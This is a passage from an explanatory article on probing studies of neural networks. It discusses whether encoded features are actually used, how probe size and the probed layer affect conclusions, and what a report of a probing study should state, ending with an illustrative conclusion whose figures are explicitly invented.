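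*Predicting Inductive Biases* and the study by Cruz and colleagues both describe a competition between features that a model can learn. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) shows that encoding a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In 3,471 fine-tuning runs on 13 versions of RoBERTa, most versions encoded both surface and linguistic features. The version with the least pretraining eventually stopped following a surface rule when the evidence contradicted it, but never adopted the rule based on word forms.

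Evidence also suggests that using information makes it more accessible. Steier trained PaiNN, one of the molecular networks, once to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap and once to predict energy. With composition removed, a linear probe explained 53% of the gap's variance in the first version and 31% in the second. Both versions had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training target. But the probe was applied to the final layer, and the gap was the first version's training target, so high accessibility is least surprising there.

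### From a probe to the later layers

Yetman makes a philosophical case for a closer link between probing and use. In this account, an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman argues that a successful probe can establish the first two conditions.

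The argument is that a deep network can learn any function that a small linear probe can learn, so the network could use any information that such a probe extracts. The analogy is to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. A large probe doesn't support this inference, because it may compute something that the later layers couldn't. Yetman therefore follows Harding in recommending the smallest successful probe within each family.

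The argument applies to what the later layers could do with suitable weights, but their actual weights are fixed. In the two-activation example above, they ignore v completely, although v is very easy to read. "Exploitable" then means only that further training could teach the network to use the information. Yetman's own definition is stricter. It requires that the system can condition its behaviour on the state, and Yetman says that finding this out is likely to require interventions. If nobody is going to retrain the network, a probe alone can't show that it meets this definition.

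What a probe result shows about the network also depends on which layer is probed. An early layer is followed by many others that could in principle compute the same function as a linear probe. The last hidden layer is followed only by the output weights, so even a modest nonlinear probe there can extract information that no choice of output weights could. Pimentel and colleagues' proposal to give the probe the same architecture as the next component addresses this, but it still measures what that component could learn to extract, rather than what it does extract.

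Testing the remaining conditions, behaviour and causal role, requires interventions, and Yetman accepts that these can also mislead. If a grease fire and a lightning strike are each enough to burn down a house, preventing only one does not save it, though both were causes. Researchers cannot repeat the fire, but they can rerun a network on the same input and disable the suspected causes separately and then together.

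### What a report of a probing study should state

Barez and colleagues recommend control-task baselines, probes no more expressive than necessary, causal tests, results for every layer, a clear distinction between encoding and use, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits. The preference for simple probes suits a study of accessibility but not one of encoded information. To judge either kind, a reader needs to know:

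1. **The claim.** Is it about what the representation encodes, what a limited probe can extract, how the activations are organised or what the network uses?
2. **The representation.** This means the model and checkpoint, the layer, the position in the text or image, any pooling or rescaling, and the number of dimensions.
3. **The label.** Readers need its exact definition, how often each value occurs, its entropy, and any other definitions the researchers tried.
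4. **The data.** How many examples were there for training, tuning and testing, and could the same words, documents or questions appear in more than one set?
5. **The probes.** The report should list every family, training algorithm and range of settings, including the ones that failed.
6. **The label budgets.** Each needs several random draws with their spread, and labels used for tuning or early stopping count towards the total.
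7. **The scores.** Log loss belongs beside accuracy. A description length needs its block boundaries, and a cost of reaching a target needs the target.
8. **The comparisons.** Useful ones are the base rates, the raw input, an untrained network, control labels, and test data on which likely correlates of the label no longer accompany it.
9. **The intervention.** If the researchers claim that the network uses the information, they should say what they changed, what else the change affected, and what happened to the output. If they didn't intervene, they should say that they haven't tested use.

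A conclusion that meets this standard might read as follows (the figures are invented): "At layer 12, a linear probe trained on 1,000 labels extracts 0.6 of the 1 bit of information about whether the subject is plural, and a two-layer probe trained on 50,000 labels extracts 0.8. Removing the linear probe's direction lowers the model's accuracy on verb agreement from 95% to 81%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 95%."
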